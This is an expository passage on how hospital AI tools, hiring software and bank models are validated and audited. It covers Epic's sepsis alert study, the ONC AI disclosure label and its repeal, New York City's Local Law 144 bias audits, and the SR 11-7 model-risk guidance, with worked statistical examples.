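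Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. External validation means testing a model on data that was not used to develop it, and the testing is usually done by people who did not develop it. The researchers reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%.

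The main measure was the "area under the curve", which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Tossing a coin would achieve 0.5, and a perfect tool would achieve 1. Epic's documentation reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At that level, the tool puts about 37 of every 100 such pairs of patients in the wrong order, compared with the 17 to 24 implied by Epic's figures.

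The next table shows the results when a score of 6 or more triggered an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended. The figures for patients without sepsis are calculated from the study's totals.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The tool missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of stays, but only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had often spotted the illness without help. Only 183 of the patients the tool correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, so the alert could have sped up treatment for about 7% of the patients with sepsis.

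A vendor could still call the tool 80% accurate, because it was correct for 30,618 of the 38,455 stays. But a tool that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93% of them, since most patients don't get sepsis. Overall accuracy doesn't show what share of cases a tool misses or what share of its alerts are false, and a hospital needs both figures when the condition is rare.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the tool as a hospital should before using it. A different threshold would have changed the number of missed cases and false alarms, so the 67% figure depends partly on the researchers' choice. But the area under the curve covers every threshold, so changing the threshold can't improve it, though retraining the model on local patients might. The study also covered only one hospital system. The tool may have worked better elsewhere, but other hospitals would have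 to test it themselves to find out.

Epic overhauled the tool in 2022, according to the health news site STAT. The company began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it, and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. The new version also relied less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. An alert that depends on an antibiotic order can score well in a test but is of little use, because the doctor already suspects an infection.

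Epic's changes dealt with the kinds of weakness that Wong and colleagues had found, so outside testing may have influenced the company, as it seems to have influenced the makers of face recognition software. But Epic also gave hospitals more work by recommending that they train the model on their own patients. Each hospital that does this has a slightly different version of the model, and neither Epic's figures nor Michigan's measure how well that version works.

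### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that used generative AI to summarise patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. By the statistical rule of three, to support that figure with 95% confidence, the company would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes a summary, that would have taken 25,000 hours.

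The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that Pieces' figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. The company denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. The two sides settled in September 2024 without a fine. In a letter to the federal government, the California Department of Justice (2026) cited the case as an example of a developer "making false claims". That goes further than the settlement did, and no court ruled on whether the figures were false.

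Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims. It must also tell customers about its products' training data, intended purpose and known limitations, and explain how misuse could harm patients.

An explanation of the figure matters because the vendor has so much freedom to define "severe." Suppose one summary in 100 contains a hallucination, and the vendor classes one hallucination in 1,000 as severe. It can then truthfully advertise a severe hallucination rate of one in 100,000, even though a doctor who reads 100 summaries a week will see a false statement about once a week. A hospital that knows the definition can at least ask for the rate of all hallucinations. Texas did not publish an error rate of its own, so hospitals still didn't know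 how often the software made mistakes.

### The 31 facts

An attorney general can question only a few companies, usually after they have sold the product, whereas the federal label applied to many vendors at once. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that runs a voluntary certification programme for medical-records software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use it, according to Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule*.

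ONC's HTI-1 rule, completed at the end of 2023, added AI to the programme. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about that tool, which the rule sorted into nine groups. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the facts had to be in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link. People in the industry compared the result to a nutrition label and often called it a "model card".

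| Group | Facts | What the vendor had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who paid for it and what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | Its intended use, patients, users and role in decisions |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Unsuitable situations, known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | Which patients were in the training data, and how relevant they were to the intended setting |
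| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps to make the results fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool elsewhere, on which patients and how |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the vendor's data and on outside data, and any studies of the effects of using it |
| Maintenance | 4 | How the vendor monitors accuracy and fairness, and results on local data |
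| Updates | 2 | How often the vendor updates the tool and corrects problems |

A complete label could have warned hospitals about a tool like Epic's sepsis alert by showing the vendor's own result next to the result from another hospital and naming whoever ran the outside test. It could also have exposed less obvious faults. The California Department of Justice describes a program, the subject of a 2019 study in *Science*, that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. Black patients often had less access to care and so cost less, which led the program to underestimate how ill they were. It could do this without data on anyone's race. A label stating that the tool predicted cost would have given hospitals a reason to ask whether cost was a good measure of illness.

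However, the label had three large gaps. It set no minimum accuracy. It did not require an outside body to repeat the vendor's tests, so a certificate confirmed that the software could display the facts, while the vendor remained responsible for the numbers. The vendor could also mark some facts, including those about external validation, as unavailable.

Even a field marked "not available" was useful, because the hospital could see that a result was missing and had reason to ask why. The hospital couldn't tell from the field whether the vendor was hiding a bad result or had never run the test.

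The rule covered only tools that the record vendor supplied as part of its certified software. If a hospital bought a tool from another company, the record system had to have a place to enter the facts, but nobody had to supply them. This left out a large part of the market, since most hospitals with generative AI had tools from developers other than their record vendor. The rule might not have covered the Pieces software unless a record vendor had supplied it.

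Vendors also had to manage the risks of each predictive tool, including risks to its validity, reliability, fairness and safety. This part of the rule was more like a management-system certificate, because it concerned the vendor's procedures.

### Who read the label

In December 2025, less than a year after the label took effect, ONC proposed removing it. ONC said in the proposed rule, HTI-5, as quoted by the California Department of Justice, that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of the label's facts. ONC also argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them.

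It is plausible that doctors rarely opened the label while treating patients, because a description of the training data is little help in deciding how to treat a patient when an alert appears. But the lack of public evidence that anyone used the label is only weak evidence that nobody did. The record vendors were in the best position to count how often people opened it, and the rule did not require them to publish that count.

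The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* argues that the label's main readers were hospital purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees, who could use it to compare vendors and check tools already in use. They would not have opened it often. If a hospital has 20 predictive tools and its AI committee reads each label once a year, that makes 20 readings a year, while the tools may produce thousands of alerts. Counting how often the label was opened would make it look almost useless, even if it had led the hospital to reject a bad tool.

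Some hospitals planned to use the label this way. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide for academic medical centres, requires the label's information when a hospital considers a new clinical AI tool. The guide treats a vendor that can't or won't supply it as out of compliance with federal certification requirements, which gave hospitals an argument to use in negotiations. It also reports that several large centres adopted the same format for tools they built themselves.

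Other evidence of demand is less direct. The Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, collected more than 150 responses from its members in March 2025, and about 90% rated transparency about AI as important. Members of a group that promotes responsible AI are more likely than most to say this, and saying it didn't commit them to anything. The California Department of Justice also reports that the coalition introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. This is better evidence because adopting the cards takes work, but it doesn't show how often they changed anyone's decision.

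There is even less evidence about how well vendors filled in the label. California's letter gives no completion rates. It warns that hospitals would find it hard to use cards with inadequate or misleading information, and suggests improving the label instead of removing it.

### The argument over removal

The proposal's section on decision support (Federal Register, 2025) began with a narrower complaint from developers, who found it expensive to support every item on a national list of health data. HTI-1 covered predictive tools that used any item on the list, including some that a medical prediction is unlikely to need, such as the type of a patient's phone number. ONC proposed a shorter list, which would have reduced the cost while keeping the label, but it also proposed removing the label entirely.

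One reason for the label's removal was political. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an earlier executive order on safe AI and told agencies to review rules that had followed from it. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the label more than six months before the revoked order, but said the two had similar aims. California replied that an executive order can't by itself justify changing a rule, because US law requires an agency to give adequate reasons of its own.

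ONC also argued that the expected benefits had not appeared, because it knew of no published research showing that the label had helped hospitals evaluate AI or use it well. This was a fair criticism of the label's supporters, who had forecast such benefits. But the label had been compulsory for less than a year, which left little time to collect data on its effects and publish a study. Before deciding, ONC could have asked vendors for usage figures or hospitals for examples of purchases the label had influenced.

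Certified vendors had a better argument about fairness between companies. They told ONC it was "unacceptable" that technology companies selling similar health AI outside the programme did not face the same requirement. An uneven rule can push buyers towards products that disclose less, and it burdens the companies that chose certification. California replied that ONC should not lower its standard to match the least regulated companies, and that its standards influenced the whole industry because nearly every hospital used certified software. Both points can be true. Extending the label to the other companies would also have answered the vendors' complaint, though ONC could not have done that through its certification programme alone.

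California's letter also described what hospitals had told the state's attorney general, who began asking them in August 2022 how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in the decision tools they bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the vendor had built its models, and said vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but reported no internal check on whether this reduced bias. These answers show that some hospitals depended on vendors for facts that the label was later meant to supply. The letter doesn't give the number of hospitals behind each answer, so we can't tell from it how common these problems were.

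### What the government kept and what it dropped

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged, whereas the proposal would have removed 34. The rule also removed the label and the risk-management requirement, with effect from 28 December. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor models for declining performance.

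Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the label, and that some told ONC the label's real readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but kept to its plan. Its reasons were that clinicians seldom opened the label, that the cost discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for federal rules against discrimination.

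Most commenters also opposed ONC's proposal to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, for similar reasons. Hospitals and doctors feared that vendors would drop the features to save money, leaving providers to check which products still had them. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to demand such features in a contract. ONC kept the criteria in response, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*.

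The same reasoning applies at least as well to AI. A small hospital can't easily insist on a table of error rates in its contract with a large record vendor. It would also find it harder to measure how many sepsis cases a model misses than to check whether a product encrypts its data. Gayed, whose investment newsletter also recommended looking at shares of the record vendor Oracle, defends treating security and AI differently. He argues that the government kept rules for security, which buyers can't easily verify for themselves, and left vendors free to decide how to explain their AI. But buyers can't easily verify the performance figures on an AI label either.

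ONC said it treated the two differently because it had seen no benefits from the label that justified the cost, and because the requirement fell on a fairly small group of developers. Vendors had to build a screen for each predictive tool and keep it up to date through every release.

The health department expects the whole rule to save $108.1 million a year, worth about $1.55 billion today if the savings continue forever and are discounted at 7% a year. Pennic describes these as savings in developers' compliance and testing costs. The total covers all 21 criteria that ONC removed or revised, so it doesn't show what the label cost. If 5,000 hospitals each had to spend an extra $21,600 a year gathering and checking facts about their AI tools, their costs would cancel out the entire saving.

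ONC predicts in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lower costs will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. More choice would help hospitals that can compare the products, but others may just face more vendors whose figures nobody has checked.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, was still evaluating the rule on the day of its release. It was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, and it approved of some decisions to leave out parts of the proposal. Its statement did not mention the AI label.

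Vendors can keep publishing the facts voluntarily. Those that complied with the rule have already built the screens and collected the information, so continuing should cost less than starting did. The unravelling argument implies that vendors with good external results will continue, but this depends on hospitals noticing which vendors have stopped.

### What the other rules cover

FDA review will fill only part of the gap. The agency had authorised more than 1,450 medical devices with AI by the end of 2025, but many hospital tools fall outside its review, including some decision aids and generative AI assistants. The Regulatory Review reports that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the devices. It also cites a 2025 analysis that found most public summaries for the FDA's most common approval route lacked details such as study design, sample size or the mix of patients. A hospital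 that buys an authorised device may therefore not know whether anyone tested it on patients like its own.

The federal rule against discrimination requires hospitals and doctors to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use information such as race, sex, age or disability. The label listed such inputs for the tools it covered. Once the label is gone, hospitals still have this duty but must get the information from vendors that no longer have to provide it. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI put more of this burden on the maker.

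Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to make the 31 facts a term of the purchase contract and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. It also advises hospitals to do their own monitoring of the tools and to record how often staff override an alert or reverse a result. A large health system could probably get such a contract. The small and rural providers who worried about privacy features would have the same weak bargaining position over AI.

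Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, is piloting the use of AI in six states to help decide whether to approve some treatments before patients receive them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after people reviewed the rest. The reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The software may have been right to pass doubtful cases to a person, so this isn't an error rate. But a buyer who knew only the 84% figure could not have told how many of the approvals came from reviewers.

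In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems including late decisions and denials that seemed wrong. Medicare did not announce the demands, so other buyers considering the same vendors could not learn from them until the records came out.

### A certificate for hospitals

In June 2026 the Joint Commission, the best-known accreditor of US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. It certifies hospitals, not the products they buy. The certification builds on guidance that the commission and the Coalition for Health AI published in September 2025. That guidance asks a hospital to put someone in charge of AI, protect patients' privacy, tell patients when AI is used in their care, keep data secure, monitor the quality of its AI tools, report safety problems confidentially, assess risks and bias,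 and train its staff. It also advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether the hospital can check it on local patients.

This resembles a management-system certificate. A hospital could meet all these requirements while using a sepsis alert that misses two-thirds of cases, as long as it monitors the alert and acts on what it finds. It should discover the problem sooner than a hospital that trusts the vendor's figure. But a patient or another hospital can't learn from the certificate how often the alert fails, and a vendor can't use a customer's certificate as proof that its product works.

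The commission's approach makes sense for tools whose performance depends on local patients and staff, as Epic's did. Its weakness is that hospitals must do much of the checking themselves, and many were not doing it before the certificate existed. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to test.

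The 2024 hospital survey gave a higher figure for accuracy checks, 70.7%, but the two surveys may have asked different questions, so the difference doesn't prove that checking became more common. Both surveys also relied on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital that ran one quick check could give the same answer as one that ran a study like Michigan's.

Small hospitals have too few cases, as well as too few staff, to measure a sepsis alert's accuracy precisely. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 stays a year, sepsis occurs in 7% of them, and the alert misses 94 of the 140 cases. The true share of missed cases is then probably between 59% and 74%, which is precise enough to show that the alert is poor. A rural hospital with 300 stays a year would see only about 21 cases. If the alert missed 14 of them, the true share could be from about 45% to 83%. The hospital would need several more years of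 data to narrow that range, and by then the vendor would probably have changed the model.

Fifteen such hospitals could get a useful answer within a year by combining their records. They would have to agree on a definition of sepsis and use the same version of the tool at the same threshold, and a much worse result at one hospital might not show in the combined figure. The vendor is better placed to organise such a test because it already knows which hospitals use which version. From 28 December, however, no federal certification rule will require it to tell the hospitals about the results.

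## Hiring software: New York City's compulsory bias audits

Since July 2023, under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. This puts the duty on the customer, whereas the federal label for hospital AI required vendors to disclose figures that no outsider had to check. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes Local Law 144 as the first law to set up a system of outside audits for AI.

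The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in screening job applicants or choosing staff for promotion, but not ordinary software such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk-email filters. The employer must post the audit summary on its website and tell applicants that it uses such a tool. Breaking these rules can cost $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year. The law doesn't specify whether each applicant counts as a separate violation, so the total could be much higher.

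The law also sets no minimum result. An employer may keep using a tool that does badly in the audit as long as the employer publishes the figures, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and chose the measure in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). For each group, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of its applicants the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a low ratio doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

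Auditors must report the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The invented figures below show why the combinations matter.

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 100 | 49 | 49% | 1.00 |
| All women | 100 | 41 | 41% | 0.84 |
| All white applicants | 100 | 49 | 49% | 1.00 |
| All Black applicants | 100 | 41 | 41% | 0.84 |
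| White men | 50 | 25 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 50 | 24 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black men | 50 | 24 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black women | 50 | 17 | 34% | 0.68 |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule for sex and for race, but Black women do much worse than any other group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in the 116 published audits they collected for *Auditing the Audits*. Every ratio below 0.8 was for race alone or for race and sex combined.

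Many tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 48 of 100 women and 52 of 100 men score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 5 of them are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the audit still shows 0.92.

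### 18 audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might. They had up to 30 minutes per employer to look through its website and its profiles on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 with vacancies in New York at the time, the students still found only 14 audits and 12 notices. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for employers such as shops and restaurants.

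The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, or may have been waiting for an auditor. Employers can also send their notices by email or post, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for any jobs. Wright and colleagues also list possible breaches, such as keeping a finished audit private. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, an uncertainty Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

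The unravelling argument fails here for the same reason. A job seeker who finds no audit can't assume the worst, because an employer that reads every application by hand doesn't publish one either. Buyers, by contrast, can think less of a vendor that publishes no audit because they know it has a product with an error rate.

Even published audits were hard to find because the city kept no central collection. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* in September 2023 that his publication had found five companies' results through its own searches and tips from lawyers and auditors. Wright and colleagues had found reports from 14 employers a month earlier.

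### Deciding that the law doesn't apply

Under DCWP's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. The employer judges whether its own use of the tool meets any of these conditions.

Suppose two employers use the same hiring software. The first gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and work experience 30% each, so the law requires an audit. The second gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each, and needs no audit as long as it doesn't use the score to overrule them. If an audit shows an impact ratio of 0.6, the first employer can adopt the second's weights and avoid another audit. The change slightly reduces the score's influence, which may help some applicants. But outsiders can't see the weights or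 tell whether managers simply follow the score anyway.

When Wright and colleagues contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Civil-society groups had warned DCWP about this before the final rule, which kept the "substantially assist" condition. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft and found that these groups often asked the city to delete the condition, while industry wanted to keep it.

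### Audits that clients paid for and kept private

Groves and colleagues also interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Wright and colleagues, who worked with the same team, report that several audit providers said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fell below the four-fifths threshold. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups.

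This is what one would expect if employers publish mainly good results, but the interviews don't show how many clients withheld a bad one. Published results look worse in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, which runs to November 2024. In 53% of those audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so some employers do publish unfavourable figures. The two findings are closer than they seem, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one low ratio.

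### What the published audits leave out

An auditor can't calculate an impact ratio for applicants whose race or sex is unknown. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9, but another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for women would be 45/140 and the ratio 0.64. If the tool selected all 40 women, the ratio would be 1.21.

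Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since ratios based on a handful of people are unreliable. In Wright and colleagues' sample, this removed 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors may also exclude some past data, such as particular periods, if the employer discloses the exclusion. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

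An employer's audit may not describe its own hiring, because the rules allow several employers that use the same tool to pool their data. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying results for software from the vendor HireVue. If one employer sets a much higher pass mark than the others, its own ratio could be worse than the pooled one.

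An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data, and about 16% of the reports did. In one of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores average about the same for every group, whatever the real software does, so the resulting ratios provided no evidence about the tool.

### What employers and vendors object to

Vendors told DCWP that the law was too broad and too burdensome, and one hiring platform wanted to let companies use an internal team instead of an independent auditor. An audit requires data as well as the auditor's fee. Employers usually rent the software, and the vendor holds much of that data. Some vendors refused to release it at first because it was sensitive or might reveal how their product worked, and confidentiality agreements also hindered its release. One auditor called vendors' cooperation one of the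 biggest obstacles to complying. Employers can fairly complain that the law makes them responsible for an audit they can't complete alone. The city put the duty on them largely because it has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) changed the calculation for scoring tools from the average to the median partway through, which delayed audits and created extra work. Auditors said clients often asked first whether an audit was worth the money.

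Publishing a low ratio also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and no federal agency has promised to spare employers that publish. Wright and colleagues argue that a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. The first federal settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, was for $365,000. That is less than a full year of maximum fines, but an employer also has to consider how likely it is to face a fine or a lawsuit. If it sees a 1% chance of a full year of maximum fines for not publishing, the expected cost is $5,475. If publishing raises its chance of a $365,000 settlement by two percentage points, the expected cost is $7,300, so not publishing is cheaper.

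The federal part of that risk may have fallen since. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the legal rule that employers can be liable for unequal results without intending to discriminate. Burrows notes that the rule is still part of the Civil Rights Act.

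Employers can also object that the impact ratio is a crude measure. If a tool selects 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The ratio also doesn't account for differences in the groups' qualifications for the job. A good ratio doesn't show that a tool is fair to everyone, since the audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also doesn't show that the tool picks good candidates, since a tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1. Some auditors share these doubts, including Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm sells software for complying with the law. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), their paper, lists the choice of metrics, the groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's problems.

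### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These potential problems concerned the quality and methods of the audits, the auditors' independence, and how the companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

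All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review could find an employer that had wrongly declared that the law didn't cover its tool, or had kept a bad audit private.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but applicants often can't tell that an employer has used a covered tool, and those who tried to complain might not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

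DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more. The first point is weak because the agency had hardly looked for violations. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the agency no such power.

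Sam Levine, who became the agency's commissioner in 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine's plan for regulating AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. With more staff, DCWP can check published audits more carefully. To find employers that should have published an audit but didn't, it would also have to ask companies without one which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores.

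## Banks: checking the models they buy

New York employers often have to audit software whose data only the vendor holds. American banks have faced a similar problem since 2011, when two federal supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on checking the models that banks use, including those they buy. Banks had more reason than employers to comply, because their supervisors regularly inspect them.

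The guidance, known as SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The OCC had already issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. By 2011 banks used models in most financial decisions, and some capital rules depended on them. The supervisors therefore extended their guidance to all models and to how banks develop, use and oversee them. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the text in 2017, generally for banks with at least $1 billion in assets.

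The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) divides model validation into three parts. Reviewers first examine whether the model's design makes sense and whether its data represent the bank's customers. Once the model is in use, they monitor whether it still works as intended. They also compare its forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that wasn't used to develop the model.

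A model's reviewers should be people who did not build it, do not use it, and have no stake in its approval. They also need enough technical skill to find faults and enough authority to get them fixed. When a bank buys a model, the developer works for another company, but the lending department that chose the model may still want it approved. The bank's reviewers are independent of that department but work for the buyer, so they are a second party in ISO/IEC terms.

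### Validating a credit score

Suppose a regional bank buys a model that estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. The vendor built it using data on loans from across the country and won't show the bank its code. The bank's reviewers start with the vendor's documents and find that few of those loans went to self-employed people, who make up a third of the bank's borrowers. They then change one input at a time. If a 1% rise in an applicant's income doubles the estimated risk, the model is probably unstable.

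Next, the reviewers run the model on 10,000 of the bank's past loans. The invented results below include the range of defaults that chance would usually produce if the model's estimates were right.

| Estimated chance of default | Loans | Expected defaults | Usual range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 28–52 | 44 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 90 | 72–108 | 101 |
| 6% | 2,000 | 120 | 99–141 | 163 |
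| 12% | 1,000 | 120 | 100–140 | 192 |
| Total | 10,000 | 370 | | 500 |

The model ranks borrowers correctly, since the actual default rate rises from 1.1% in the safest group to 19.2% in the riskiest. But it underestimates the risk in the two riskiest groups. The bank could use the model to decide which applications need a closer look. If it also used the model's estimates to set interest rates, it would charge borrowers in those two groups too little. At a loss of $10,000 per default, the 130 unexpected defaults would cost $1.3 million.

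The usual ranges for expected defaults assume that borrowers default independently of each other. A local recession could cause many defaults at once, so the reviewers should check loans from other years before blaming the model. They also can't test the model on applicants the bank rejected, because nobody knows whether those people would have repaid.

The bank could now raise the estimates for the riskier groups and test the adjusted model against the original. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant faults until it has fixed them, except under very tight limits. If the faults are too severe to fix, it should reject the model.

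After approval, the bank would have to wait a year to learn which new borrowers default. In the meantime it can watch for early signs such as missed first payments, and compare the model's estimates with scores from a credit bureau. It should also record how often loan officers overrule the model. If their decisions consistently turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs revising.

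### How the buyer's duty reaches the seller

The 2011 guidance applied to banks and placed no duty on vendors. But it said banks should require vendors to explain a product's design and intended use, supply test results, and state its limitations. It also said banks should expect vendors to keep monitoring the product and share the results with customers. If a vendor refused, a bank had a harder time justifying the product to an examiner.

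Even if the vendor had tested the product, each bank was expected to check it against the bank's own outcomes and to justify any settings it had changed. The bank also needed a contingency plan in case the vendor closed or stopped supporting the model. For a credit score, that might mean keeping an older model ready or arranging a second supplier.

Banks made these demands even of companies that thought the guidance did not apply to them. In *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products*, the cybersecurity company Proofpoint tells banks that the requirement does not cover its products because it does not build financial models. Proofpoint probably published this standard answer because customers kept asking.

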